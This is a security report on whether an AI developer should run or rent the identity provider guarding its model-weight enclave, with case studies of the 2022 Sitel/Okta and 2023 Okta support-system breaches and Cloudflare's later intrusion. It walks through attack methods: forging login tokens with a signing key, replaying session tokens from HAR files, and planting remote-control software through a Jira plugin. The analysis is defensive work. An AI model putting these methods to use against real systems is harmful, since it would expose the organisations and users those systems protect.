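# Self-operated and vendor-hosted identity providers for a high-security enclave

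## What an identity provider does and who can run it

An identity provider is a service that checks who a person is and issues signed proof of the result to other systems. Most office workers use one daily when they log in once and can then open their mail, code store and payroll site without another password. A system that relies on this proof to admit people is called a relying party. The identity provider depends on a directory, which is the database of users, groups and permissions. Companies such as Okta and Microsoft offer identity providers as online services, and an organisation can also run one on its own servers.

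With an identity provider, relying parties never handle users' passwords, and the organisation manages every account in one place. However, this arrangement also concentrates risk. *The Identity Crisis* (Alpár, Hoepman and Siljee, 2011) noted that a single login layer makes each user's credentials more valuable because they give access to more services. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the provider, which can give access to every user's account at every relying party.

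A frontier AI developer's identity provider may control access to its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough hardware can use to run the model. The developer can keep the weights in a weight enclave, a restricted environment where it stores and uses them, separate from the company's ordinary network. OpenAI has described a guarded research environment of its own, and a draft standard known as SL5 sets requirements for a very strict one. People still need to get into the enclave, and its login gateway, job console and administration tools are relying parties that admit anyone who presents a valid token. The developer therefore has to decide whether to run the identity provider that issues those tokens or rent it from a vendor.

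### SAML and OpenID Connect

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for login systems, cites two protocols as examples of how the signed proof is sent. The older is SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language), a 2005 standard for XML documents that one system uses to send another facts about a user. *Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML) V2.0 Technical Overview* (Ragouzis, Hughes and colleagues, 2008) gives a typical statement in plain English: this user is John Doe, this is his email address, and he logged in with a password.

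OpenID Connect does the same job as SAML but uses messages in JSON, a lighter text format. *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2* (Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) describes it as "a simple identity layer on top of the OAuth 2.0 protocol". OAuth lets one application get limited access to a person's data at another, but it has no standard way to state who logged in or how. The International Telecommunication Union published the OpenID Connect specification as one of its own recommendations in May 2025. The signed statement is called an assertion in SAML and an ID Token in OpenID Connect. This report uses "login token" for both.

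### One login, step by step

NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs* divides a login into seven stages. In the first two, before the user logs in, someone creates the account and someone loads it into the identity provider. The other five take place when the user tries to log in, for example when a researcher wants to open the enclave's job console.

1. The researcher's browser asks for the console. The console has no open session for that browser, so it redirects the browser to the identity provider, with a request that contains the console's identifier and a nonce, a random value for this login only.
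2. The researcher authenticates to the provider, for instance with a password and a hardware security key.
3. The provider looks the researcher up in the directory to see whether the account is active and which groups it belongs to.
4. The provider writes a login token and signs it with its signing key.
5. The token reaches the console, either through the browser or over a direct connection between the two servers.
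6. The console checks the token and opens a session.

The console plays no part in step 2. OpenID Connect Core 1.0 leaves the method of authentication out of scope. A token can include the method used, but the provider supplies that information too, so the console cannot independently detect whether the provider accepted a weak password or no credential at all.

### The token check

The signature in step 4 depends on a pair of keys. The provider keeps the private one, the signing key, and publishes the other. The signing key turns a message into a signature. The public key can confirm that signature but cannot produce a new one. With these, the console's rule in step 6 is:

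A relying party accepts a message if the signature verifies under the public key, the issuer is the expected identity provider, the audience is that relying party, and the message has not expired.

The message is the body of the token. Its issuer field names the provider, its audience field the intended relying party, and its subject field the user. Subject identifiers are unique only within one issuer, so a relying party that accepts two providers has to read the issuer and subject together or it may confuse two people. Sakimura and colleagues' sample token expires 1,000 seconds after issue, just under 17 minutes. NIST wants a token's lifetime to be no longer than the relying party needs to set up a session.

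Each condition stops a particular attack. Without the audience check, a thief could take a token that the researcher obtained for the canteen's booking site and present it to the job console. The expiry time limits how long a stolen token can be used. NIST also requires the relying party to refuse a token it has already accepted and, if it sent a nonce in its request, to confirm that the token contains that nonce.

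The rule does not check the password or the hardware key of step 2, so an attacker who can use the signing key needs neither. The attacker writes a message that names the researcher as subject, the console as audience and an expiry ten minutes away, then signs it. Verify returns 1 because the signature is genuine, and the fields match because the attacker chose them. To get the nonce, the attacker starts a login at the console and copies the value out of the request. *OIDC²* (Primbs and Menth, 2023) makes the same point about the provider itself, which needs only its private key to impersonate a user. NIST lists the case among its threats to federated login and warns that an attack on a provider can spread to every system that relies on it.

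A forger with only a copied key still has to deliver the token. This is trivial when tokens travel through the browser, because the forger controls the browser. In OpenID Connect's authorization code flow, the relying party collects the token directly from the provider's server, so the forger would also need to control that server or intercept the connection. An intruder inside the provider may well have both the key and control of the server. For this flow, OpenID Connect Core (Sakimura et al.) lets the relying party skip the signature check and rely on the server's web certificate to confirm where the token came from. NIST requires the signature check. A console that skips it will accept whatever the provider's server sends, whether or not the real key signed it.

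Many operators keep the signing key in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key on request but does not let anyone copy it out. An intruder who controls the provider's server can still use the module to sign, just as the provider does, but cannot continue after losing access to the server, because they have no copy of the key.

An attacker who controls the directory can do nearly as much as one who has the signing key. They can register a new hardware key on the researcher's account, or add an account to the group with access to the weights. The provider will then sign a token that matches the directory, so the attacker doesn't need to forge one.

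### What happens after login

The console no longer needs the login token after accepting it. It then gives the browser a session token, a value that the browser sends with every later request so that the researcher need not log in again. Sakimura and colleagues note that the login token's expiry is unrelated to the length of the session, and NIST expects the session at the relying party to last much longer than the token in most cases.

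Anyone who steals a session token can bypass the login, including any hardware key check. Such tokens were central to the Okta breach of autumn 2023, in which intruders took customers' support files. A session can also outlast the user's account. When an administrator ends a user's session at the identity provider, sessions at the relying parties may continue unless the two systems exchange a sign-out message. To remove someone quickly, an enclave has to arrange for that message or close the sessions itself.

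The provider keeps its own session with the browser and can use it to issue tokens for further relying parties without prompting the user again. This makes single sign-on convenient, but it also means that a stolen provider session may give an attacker access to several systems. OpenID Connect lets a relying party limit this risk by setting a maximum age for the user's last active authentication. If that authentication is older, a provider that follows the specification must ask the user to authenticate again.

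### Who can run the provider

A hosted provider serves many customers from one system. Each customer has a tenant with its own users, settings and administrators, but all tenants share the software and the supplier's staff. They may also share signing keys. Microsoft's 2016 notice *Required practice for applications integrating with Azure Active Directory* calls its keys "global signing keys", which suggests that one set served many tenants. When tenants share keys, only the fields inside a token distinguish one customer's users from another's, so a relying party that checks those fields carelessly may admit another customer's users. Oracle's *Identity Token Validation* instead directs programmers to a signing certificate for their own tenant. Separate keys limit what an attacker can reach with one stolen key, but the supplier still holds the private keys.

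The supplier also decides when keys change. Microsoft replaces its signing keys at unannounced intervals, and immediately in an emergency. Okta's *Key rotation* gives a schedule of four changes a year, which Okta may alter without notice. Okta customers can switch to manual rotation on custom authorization servers, but not on the standard one Okta provides for the organisation.

Key rotation, routine for an ordinary web application, is awkward for an enclave with few outside connections. A relying party that lacks the new public key rejects valid tokens, so Microsoft advises applications to check for new keys every 24 hours, and immediately when they receive a token they cannot validate. An enclave with a hosted provider therefore needs either a standing connection to fetch the keys or a process for carrying them in by hand, which Microsoft regards as less secure and less reliable. The connection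 also needs protection, because an attacker who substitutes a public key on its way to the relying party can use the matching private key to sign tokens that the relying party will accept.

Neither protocol requires a vendor-hosted provider. Mainka, Mladenov and Schwenk (2015) observed in *On the security of modern Single Sign-On Protocols* that companies can set up their own and avoid depending on an outside one. A self-operated provider can run software that a vendor sells and supports, or open-source software that the organisation takes directly from the project. Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity provider, is available both ways because the software company Red Hat sells a supported build. The code is largely the same in both versions, and Red Hat's customers pay for packaging, testing and support.

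Keycloak administrators use a web console to manage users, applications, roles and groups within a space that Red Hat's *Configuring realms* calls a realm. The administrator roles that Red Hat lists for its earlier single sign-on product include one for managing users, one for viewing events and one called "impersonation". Granting that last role carelessly could do much of the harm that a stolen signing key could. According to Keycloak's *Realm Keys*, the software stores its signing keys locally and never shares them with applications. If a key leaks, the operator has to generate a new pair, delete the old one and send applications a cut-off date so that they refuse tokens issued before it. A hosted provider's staff would generate the new pair and delete the old one for a customer, if they noticed the leak.

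| | Shared hosted service | Vendor software on the developer's servers | Open-source software on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of the signing key | Supplier | Developer | Developer |
| People who can edit the directory | Developer's administrators; supplier staff with enough access | Developer's administrators; anyone who controls the server or database | The same as for vendor software |
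| Responsibility for patches | Supplier writes and installs them | Vendor writes them; developer installs them | Project writes them; developer tracks, tests and installs them |
| Readers of the logs | Supplier; developer sees what the service exposes | Developer; vendor sees what the developer sends for support | Developer |

These are the usual arrangements, but contracts or product options can change them. The supplier's staff in the second row of the hosted column can include contractors. In January 2022, intruders reached Okta through a support contractor's workstation. The logs matter most after an incident. A developer with a hosted provider can usually see its own users' logins, but evidence that someone misused the signing key may be in systems that only the supplier can search.

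### The two exposures

Supplier compromise is an attack that reaches an organisation through a company whose service or software it uses. An attacker who compromises a hosted identity provider can forge a token or alter the directory without touching any of the developer's machines. The developer's relying parties are configured to trust the provider, so they may admit the attacker even if the developer has secured the enclave perfectly.

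The other risk is the developer's own operational mistakes, such as failing to install a patch, leaving a copy of the signing key in an old backup, letting three people share an administrator account, or being unable to restore the directory after a disk fails. A customer of a hosted provider can also make some of these mistakes, particularly with administrator accounts and group membership. A developer that runs its own provider can make all of them, and its team is probably much smaller than Okta's or Microsoft's and has seen fewer attacks.

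A developer that runs its own identity provider is still exposed to its suppliers. Outsiders wrote Keycloak, the operating system beneath it, the code libraries inside it and the firmware of the hardware security module, and malicious code in most of these could misuse the signing key from within. Self-operation changes how a compromised supplier can reach the key. A hosted provider's systems use the live key all day, so an intruder there can misuse it immediately. A software supplier's malicious code first has to arrive in a release that the developer installs, and the developer can hold that release back, inspect it and run it on a test system. Waiting is also risky, because many releases fix flaws that attackers can read about on the day the fix appears.

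## Okta in January 2022: a support contractor's workstation

In January 2022 an intruder took control of a computer at Sitel, which supplied Okta with customer support staff. The engineer who used the computer was logged in to Okta's support tools, and the intruder used them to access customers' tenants. Most of those customers had probably chosen Okta without ever thinking about Sitel.

Lapsus$, which later posted screenshots from the computer, was a loose group of extortionists based mainly in Britain and Brazil. Some were teenagers, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). The Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts that studies major cyber incidents, concluded that Okta's customers were the real targets.

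### The intrusion

Sitel blamed a legacy network from a recent acquisition; it had bought the support company Sykes in September 2021. The security researcher Bill Demirkapi then published what he said was the security firm Mandiant's report on the intrusion. According to the summary in The Record's *Okta says two customers breached during January security incident*, the intruders exploited a Windows flaw, used off-the-shelf tools to bypass the security software and ran a program that extracts stored passwords. They also created accounts for themselves and opened a spreadsheet called "DomAdmins-LastPass.xlsx", whose name suggests a list of administrators' passwords.

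Okta received its first alert at 23:18 UTC on 20 January, according to the timeline in Okta (2022). Someone at a new location had added a password as a way to log in to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the second-factor prompt, so the login failed. Okta's security team declared an incident 28 minutes after the alert. At 00:28 on 21 January, 70 minutes after the alert, Okta's service desk ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account.

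Okta had blocked an attempt to log in as the engineer from somewhere else. It did not yet know that the intruder could also operate the engineer's own computer through Remote Desktop Protocol, a standard way to control a Windows machine remotely. That computer was already logged in to Okta, so the intruder did not have to log in. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop that its owner had left open in a coffee shop.

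### What SuperUser allowed

The engineer did most support work in SuperUser, an application Okta built for basic management of customers' tenants. Despite its name, SuperUser did not grant full administrator rights. According to Okta, a support engineer can look up users, groups and applications, read a tenant's system log, switch product features on or off, and reset a user's password or second factors, but cannot create or delete users. Okta also said that Sitel's staff could not download customer databases.

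A password reset sends a link or a temporary password to the user's own email addresses, and the engineer cannot choose the new password. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) therefore argued that an intruder in SuperUser could trigger resets repeatedly but could not log in without also controlling the user's mailbox. That is a real barrier, but Lapsus$ was better placed than most to overcome it because the group bought stolen credentials and hijacked phone numbers to intercept login codes. Okta also sends resets to a user's secondary address, which may be a personal account that the employer does not protect. An intruder who already had that mailbox could probably have cleared the user's second factors in SuperUser and then used the reset link.

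An engineer needs a separate permission, which Okta calls Support Access or impersonation, to see a tenant as its administrators see it. Only the customer's super administrator can grant it, for eight hours by default, and the customer's log records each use. Password resets seem to have had no such technical restriction. Okta's rules require engineers to get spoken or written consent from the customer first, but a hijacker could ignore that requirement. One of the screenshots showed the email address of an employee at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Okta for staff logins. Cloudflare (2022) concluded from a pop-up in the same image that the hacker could have started a password reset.

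### 366 customers or two

The higher of Okta's two published figures for affected customers was 366, about 2.5% of its customers. Sitel's forensic firm had found that the intruder had access to Sitel's environment from 16 to 21 January. To get a worst-case figure, Okta went through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel employee had opened in SuperUser during those five days. The count is an upper bound because it includes all of Sitel's legitimate support work.

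Okta hired a forensic firm of its own and on 19 April announced the lower figure, two customers. It said the intruder had controlled one workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. In that time the intruder opened both customers' tenants in SuperUser and saw some information in Slack and Jira, which Okta used for chat and for tracking work. Okta told the two customers but did not name them in the announcement.

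Okta said that the intruder was "unable to successfully perform" any configuration change, password or second-factor reset, or impersonation, and could not log in directly to any Okta account. Okta's wording leaves unclear which of these the intruder attempted, apart from the failed login on 20 January. Impersonation would have failed without a grant from the customer's super administrator. SuperUser did let engineers start resets, however, and Okta did not say what prevented the intruder from doing so.

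The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the 25 minutes conflicted with the earlier forensic report. Both findings can be true if the intruder spent five days in Sitel's network but only 25 minutes on a machine with access to Okta. Okta had caused some of the confusion. Its chief security officer, Bradbury (2022), first said in *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims* that the attacker had access to the engineer's laptop for the five days. A day later, Okta said that the attacker had access to the Sitel environment during that period.

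Two customers is the better estimate of the harm because it comes from an examination of what the intruder did. Okta commissioned the report behind that estimate, but gave the report to the customers it had originally counted so they could check it. The figure of 366 is still useful as a measure of reach, because one contractor's staff opened the tenants of up to that many organisations in five days of mostly ordinary work. An intruder with longer or wider control of Sitel's machines could have done the same.

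### Sixty days without a warning

Okta's customers heard nothing from Okta about the incident until the screenshots appeared.

| Date in 2022 (UTC) | Event | Days since Okta suspended the account |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January | Okta sends its evidence to Sitel, which has hired a forensic firm | 0 |
| 28 February | The forensic firm finishes its investigation | 38 |
| 10 March | The firm dates its report to Sitel | 48 |
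| 17 March | Sitel gives Okta a summary | 55 |
| 22 March, about 03:30 | Lapsus$ posts the screenshots | 60 |
| 22 March, 12:27 | Okta receives the full report | 60 |
| 19 April | Okta announces its final findings | 88 |

The forensic firm worked for Sitel, so its findings had to pass through Sitel and then Okta to reach customers. The summary of 17 March did not contain the screenshots. Okta later admitted that it should have acted faster on that summary, and that it "should have more actively and forcefully compelled information from Sitel" from the start. In its defence, it said that in January it knew only of an account takeover it had blocked.

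That defence is only partly convincing. Once Okta decided to count the tenants that Sitel had opened, it did so in about a day from its own logs. The forensic report supplied the dates, but Okta could have chosen a cautious date range in January and told the customers whose tenants Sitel had opened in that period what to look for.

Okta's first statements on 22 March said that its service "has not been breached" and that customers did not need to take corrective action. It then announced that 366 customers might be affected. Forrester's *Okta Lapsus$ Compromise* criticized the successive statements for only adding ambiguity. Okta was right in the narrow sense that nobody had taken over an Okta account or broken into the login service. However, the intruder had used support access to tenants, which was part of what Okta's customers had bought.

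### How Cloudflare checked its own exposure

Cloudflare learned of the compromise when an employee emailed its security team a link to a tweet, eight minutes after the tweet appeared. Within another 20 minutes, the team had found no suspicious log events for the employee shown in the tweet's screenshot, but it suspended that person's account as a precaution. It then identified the 144 employees who had reset a password or changed a second factor since 1 December, and made them all reset again and prove their identity on a video call. Okta confirmed at 07:57, about four and a half hours after the first email, that its support console showed no relevant activity for Cloudflare.

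Cloudflare could move this fast because it did not depend on Okta for its evidence. It copied Okta's logs to its own systems every five minutes, so an intruder at Okta could not alter entries Cloudflare had already stored. It also compared the password resets in Okta's log with its own email records, because it was unsure whether it could trust a breached supplier's logs. Its staff logged in with hardware keys, so an attacker would have had to replace a user's key as well as the password, which would have been easy to spot.

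Okta keeps system log events for three months, so a customer without its own copies would have lost entries from 21 January around 21 April, two days after Okta announced its final findings. The relevant entries were also hard to find. Cloudflare said it was unclear which name a support engineer's actions would appear under in the log. Okta published a search for resets by its support staff, but it also returned resets that users had made themselves, and Okta did not correct it until 12 April.

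These checks could all show misuse of a Cloudflare account through Okta's normal functions, but Cloudflare still needed Okta to learn what the intruder had only read in SuperUser.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board's conclusions

In August 2023, the Cyber Safety Review Board released its review of attacks by Lapsus$ and similar groups. It used the Okta case, without naming the company, as an example of a three-stage attack that went through a contractor and a service provider to reach the provider's customers. Only six of the 12 victim organisations the board approached took part, so its account of the victims is incomplete.

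The Board found that some companies had never included their outsourcing firms in their assessment of what an attacker could reach, even though those firms had sensitive access. Most contracts did not clearly define each party's duties in an incident. The Board also cited a survey in which only 34% of respondents believed a supplier would report a breach to them. It recommended that companies put security requirements into their contracts and consider requiring contractors to use the client's hardware for highly sensitive work.

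The Board found weak identity and access management at every organisation it studied. Codes sent by text message or voice call were easy to intercept, while hardware-backed login keys resisted the attackers best. The Board recommended requiring a fresh login with a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key, for each sensitive transaction. In the Sitel case, the intruder took over a machine after its user had logged in. If SuperUser had required the engineer to touch a hardware key before each reset or before opening each tenant, the intruder could not have done either through remote control of the screen alone.

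### Okta's remedies

Okta ended its contract with Sitel and cut off Sitel's accounts by 26 March 2022. It also said it would directly manage every contractor device with access to its support tools, limit what support engineers could see, and make their use of those tools more visible in customers' logs. In October, Okta (2022) said it had completed its plan and that support contractors' technology now had to match its own.

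Dropping Sitel removed one contractor, but Okta continued to use others. Device management is the more important change because Okta can now examine a compromised contractor machine itself, without waiting weeks for another company's forensic report, which answers the main criticism of the delay. Device management also comes close to the Board's advice on client-owned hardware. Narrower views reduce what an intruder can learn.

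Customers now have somewhat better control over impersonation. Okta's settings let them grant read-only administrator access for 24 hours for a particular case, and Okta's support staff cannot change a user's email address, which would be an easy way to redirect a reset. But the job description still lets engineers reset passwords and second factors with the customer's consent, and Okta's listed remedies do not require a fresh key touch for each reset. An intruder on a workstation that Okta manages could therefore still misuse a live session until someone noticed. Okta's promise to communicate faster was hard to judge until the breach of autumn 2023. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare discovered an attack on its own systems that October and traced it to Okta.

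### What self-operation would have changed

A self-operated provider would not have involved Sitel or SuperUser. No supplier's support engineer would have had standing access to the directory, and the developer could have examined the workstation and the provider's logs on the day of the alert. A vendor that supports self-operated software may still ask for logs or a screen-sharing session, but the developer decides each time what to show.

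The developer would still need support staff with workstations who can reset a login when a researcher loses a key. Lapsus$ and similar groups phoned help desks to talk staff into resetting credentials, and offered employees money for access. An attacker who hijacked an administrator's machine could also do more damage at a self-operated provider than was done through the Sitel machine at Okta, because a Keycloak administrator with full rights can create users and SuperUser could not. A developer that wants limits like SuperUser's has to set up a restricted support role itself and keep full administrators off everyday machines. The developer also needs someone on duty who would notice a new login factor from an unfamiliar location and suspend the account within 70 minutes.

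The Board's evidence also includes attacks on identity software that organisations run themselves. Lapsus$ exploited Active Directory, Microsoft's directory software for an organisation's own servers, in an estimated 40 to 60% of its compromises. Another intruder got in through a known flaw in the login product ForgeRock OpenAM, although a patch was already available.

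## Okta in autumn 2023: stolen support files and what customers did

In September 2023 an intruder logged in to Okta's customer support case system. This took only a username and password, whereas the attacker in the Sitel compromise had needed a support contractor's computer. Between 28 September and 17 October the intruder took files belonging to 134 customers, then used session tokens from some of those files to take over login sessions at five of them. Cloudflare, one of the five, overlooked a few stolen credentials in its response, and the attacker used them to get back into its systems that November.

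### From a saved password to an administrator's session

The password belonged to a service account, an account meant to be used by software. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, traced the leak to an Okta employee who had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop. The service account's username and password were saved in the employee's personal Google account. Bradbury thought the intruder had most likely broken into that account or one of the employee's own devices.

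The service account could view and update customers' support cases. Service accounts often have no second factor because software cannot touch a hardware key or approve a phone prompt. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) quoted the journalist Dan Goodin, who argued that Okta should have limited the network addresses that could connect to the account. With that limit, the intruder could not have logged in from their own machine with the password alone.

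The intruder was after recordings of customers' browser traffic, called HTTP Archive (HAR) files. When an Okta page isn't working properly, support staff often ask the customer for a HAR file, which records the exchanges between the browser and the website so that an engineer can reproduce the fault. The file also contains the cookies that the browser sent, which can include the session token.

1. A customer's administrator logs in to Okta, records the fault and uploads the HAR file to the support case.
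2. The intruder downloads the file through the service account.
3. The intruder copies the session token out of the file and loads it into another browser.
4. Okta receives a valid token and treats the intruder as the administrator, who has already passed the password and hardware key checks.

The token works only until the session ends, so the intruder had to act quickly. BeyondTrust, a security company, saw the first attempt to access its Okta tenant within 30 minutes of uploading a file.

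Okta's first public notice, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury), advised customers to remove credentials, cookies and session tokens from HAR files before sharing them. This is good advice, but Okta's support staff had asked for the files. Okta was also better placed than its customers to strip out the tokens, because every file passed through its upload page.

### 1Password's unexpected email

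The password-manager company 1Password was the first customer to report an attack. A member of its IT team had uploaded a HAR file over hotel Wi-Fi. According to 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023), someone used the session recorded in the file to enter the company's Okta administration portal early on 29 September. Okta blocked an attempt to open the employee's personal dashboard, but the intruder could still change settings.

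The intruder edited and activated a connection that let 1Password's Okta tenant act as a relying party and accept logins from Google as a second identity provider. Anyone with a suitable Google account could have used this route after the stolen session expired. The intruder then asked Okta for a report listing administrators. Okta emailed the employee about the report, and the employee, who had not requested it, alerted the security team.

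Over the weekend 1Password cleared its administrators' sessions, replaced their credentials and reduced the number of super administrators. It also shortened administrators' sessions and refused logins from other identity providers. The attacker returned on Monday 2 October and tried the Google connection, but 1Password had already removed it. *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023) reported that the attacker had reached no user data. An update two days later confirmed that the attack had not affected 1Password's Google system either.

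1Password contained the attack quickly, but its investigators initially got the cause wrong. Their leading theory was malware on the employee's laptop, although a scan found none. They had also considered the support system, but Okta's logs had no record of anyone opening the HAR file until after the attack. To test the logs, the investigators downloaded the file from the support case and confirmed that an entry appeared. The test was sensible, but it didn't cover the different route the intruder had used to reach the file.

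### Why Okta missed the downloads

When a user opened a customer's file from within a support case, Okta's support system created a log event tied to that file, but when a user went directly to the Files tab, as the intruder did, it created a different event with a different record ID. Okta's investigators looked at who had opened the affected cases and then at the logs linked to those cases, so they missed the downloads for 14 days.

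Okta finally found the theft with evidence from BeyondTrust. On 2 October, after a BeyondTrust administrator uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request, someone with an IP address in Malaysia tried to use the administrator's session. BeyondTrust allowed access to the administration console only from devices it managed, so Okta blocked the attempt. The intruder then switched to Okta's API, which lets programs send commands, and it accepted the stolen session token without checking the device. BeyondTrust (2023) found that the intruder had created an account called "svc_network_backup", a name chosen to resemble its real service accounts.

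BeyondTrust's monitoring software flagged the activity, and its staff disabled the new account before anyone could use it. The administrator logged in with a phishing-resistant method, which let the investigators rule out a fake login page as the source of the stolen token. They found no sign of an intruder on the administrator's machines, but they did find the HAR file, which stood out because staff rarely made one. By 3 October they had concluded that the breach was probably at Okta, and they asked Okta's support staff to bring in the company's security team.

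Okta's deputy chief information security officer, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that Okta initially believed the alert did not come from a breach of its own systems. BeyondTrust made its case again in calls on 11 and 13 October, and found discrepancies in the support logs that Okta sent it. On 13 October it gave Okta an IP address that the attacker had used. Okta searched its support logs for that address, and on 16 October it found the service account and file downloads it had not seen before. It disabled the account the next day.

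The two types of log event explain why Okta's first search failed, but they don't fully excuse the delay. By 2 October two customers had reported hijacked administrator sessions, and each had recently uploaded a HAR file to the same support system. Okta also had access to the attackers' addresses from the start, because it hosted both tenants, and it could have searched its support logs for them on the first day. The intruder may have used different addresses for the downloads in the 1Password case, but the search would have taken little effort.

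### Cloudflare's detection in October

When Okta disabled the service account on 17 October, it also revoked the session tokens in the HAR files it knew the intruder had taken. But its logs arrived late and lacked the last hours of the intrusion. Okta noticed the gap on 18 October, found more stolen files on the 19th and revoked the tokens in those as well.

The attacker used the interval to get into Cloudflare's Okta tenant. On 18 October, according to Zaman and colleagues, the attacker took a token from a Cloudflare employee's support ticket, used it to open a session with administrator rights and compromised two employee accounts within Okta. The token was probably in one of the files that Okta had not yet found. Cloudflare's security team detected the attack and contacted Okta more than 24 hours before Okta notified Cloudflare. The team used its own network and access logs to trace how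 far the attacker had got, and found no access to customer data or production systems.

According to Okta's timeline, 1Password, BeyondTrust and an unnamed company reported suspicious activity before Okta had found the breach. The unnamed company did so on 12 October. Cloudflare also detected the attack, so four of the five customers with hijacked sessions noticed it before Okta warned them. The three named companies all sell security products and probably watch their logs more closely than most. Even so, 1Password's first clue was an automatic email that the attacker could have avoided by not requesting one report. Some of the attacker's actions in 1Password's tenant, such as viewing groups, produced no log entries visible to the customer.

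### The list of support users

On 29 November Okta announced that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of all users of the affected support system. Duo reported that Okta's investigators had recreated the reports the intruder ran and noticed that one downloaded report was larger than the version they had produced in their first investigation. It contained the full list of users. For nearly 97% of them, the only contact details exposed were a name and email address. The remaining entries had other details, such as a phone number, job role or last login date.

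The new finding led to headlines such as Axios' *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023). Both figures are correct, but they measure different harms. The intruder took support files from 134 customers, less than 1% of the total, and some of those files contained tokens that gave access to live sessions. The later figure counts customers on a stolen contact list, which nobody could use to log in.

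The list could still help an attacker choose whom to deceive, because many people on it were Okta administrators. Shortly before the breach became public, attackers had broken into the casino companies Caesars and MGM by persuading employees to reset the second factors on Okta administrator accounts. Okta said that 6% of its customers, more than 1,000 organisations, had administrators who logged in without a second factor.

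Okta's customers in its FedRAMP High and Defense Department Impact Level 4 environments, which are built to strict US government standards, were not on the list because they had a separate support system. A hosted provider can therefore isolate some customers from a breach of its ordinary support desk. A developer that rents its identity provider should ask for the same separation and check that it covers support files as well as the login service.

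Okta then hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg to investigate independently. According to Okta, the firm found no malicious activity beyond what Okta had already reported.

### Cloudflare's four forgotten credentials

The October attack also exposed Cloudflare credentials. The company set out to rotate them all, replacing each one so that the old value would stop working, but it missed four out of thousands. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas explain in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that staff had wrongly believed these four were unused. Three of them gave access to parts of a system that ran Atlassian software on Cloudflare's own server: the Jira ticket database, the Confluence wiki and the Bitbucket code store.

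| Credential left unrotated | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Service token for Moveworks | Remote access to the Atlassian system |
| Service account for Smartsheet | Administrator rights in Jira |
| Service account for Bitbucket | Source code |
| Service account for an Amazon cloud environment | Cloudflare's app marketplace, with no access to customer data or the global network |

The attacker began testing the credentials on 14 November. They failed on Cloudflare's Okta tenant and customer dashboard but worked on the Amazon environment. The next day the attacker used the Moveworks token to get through Cloudflare's access gateway, then the Smartsheet account to enter Jira and the wiki. The attacker searched for words such as "secret", "token" and "remote access", which suggests they were looking for a way deeper into the company. They opened 202 of about 194,000 wiki pages and 36 of about two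 million tickets, including tickets about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach.

On 16 November the attacker created an Atlassian account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a fallback in case Cloudflare disabled the Smartsheet account. On 22 November the attacker used the Smartsheet account's administrator rights to install Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely, through a Jira plugin. This gave the attacker continuous access to the Atlassian server. The attacker then looked at 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and packaged 76 of them for download. Almost all of the 76 dealt with backups, identity, remote access or the running of the global network. Cloudflare could not confirm that the copies had left the server but assumed that they had.

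Cloudflare discovered the intrusion on 23 November through an automatic alert, two minutes after the attacker added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. Staff disabled the account within 35 minutes of the alert and found the fake employee account 48 minutes later. Sliver did not depend on either account, and staff did not remove it until almost 20 hours after the alert. The attacker's last known activity was about an hour before that removal.

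Hardware keys and network segmentation kept the attacker out of most other systems. The keys protected employees' accounts, but the four credentials belonged to software and needed no key, like the account used to enter Okta's support system. Segmentation, which divides a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest, confined the attacker to the Atlassian server and the isolated Amazon environment. The attacker also tried and failed to reach a console server in a São Paulo data centre that Cloudflare had not yet put into service, although Cloudflare had failed to enforce one access rule there.

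Cloudflare's clean-up was far larger than the intrusion. From 27 November to 5 January, a large part of its technical staff worked on "Code Red", rotating more than 5,000 production credentials, examining 4,893 systems for signs of the attacker, and reinstalling and restarting every machine in the global network. Cloudflare also sent the São Paulo equipment back to its manufacturers and replaced it even though they found nothing wrong. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed.

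Cloudflare thought the attacker was probably working for a government and wanted lasting access to its global network, which helps explain why Cloudflare responded so extensively to such limited access. Changing thousands of credentials makes any stolen ones among them useless, but a developer whose model weights are stolen has no similar remedy, because the attacker's copy keeps working whatever the developer changes.

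Okta's breach exposed the credentials, but the November intrusion happened because Cloudflare left four of them working. Prince and colleagues accept this and say that Atlassian, Amazon, Moveworks and Smartsheet were not at fault. If Cloudflare had been right that the four were unused, deleting them would have disrupted nothing. The safer rule is to delete any credential without a known use, since the worst likely result is that a program stops working and its owner complains.

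Hosting Atlassian's software on its own servers did not protect Cloudflare and may have made the intrusion worse. Administrator rights in Jira let the attacker install a program on a machine inside Cloudflare's network. If Atlassian had hosted the software, the attacker could still have read the tickets and code but probably would not have gained access to that machine. A self-operated identity provider carries a similar risk if its administrators can add plugins, because an attacker with a stolen administrator account could then take control of the server and its signing key.

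### What Okta changed

Okta announced four remedies on 3 November 2023. It had disabled the service account, blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops and added monitoring to the support system. The fourth was a product change that would make administrators log in again if Okta detected that their network had changed. The attacks on 1Password and BeyondTrust came from rented servers on networks that the administrators did not normally use, so this check would probably have stopped both.

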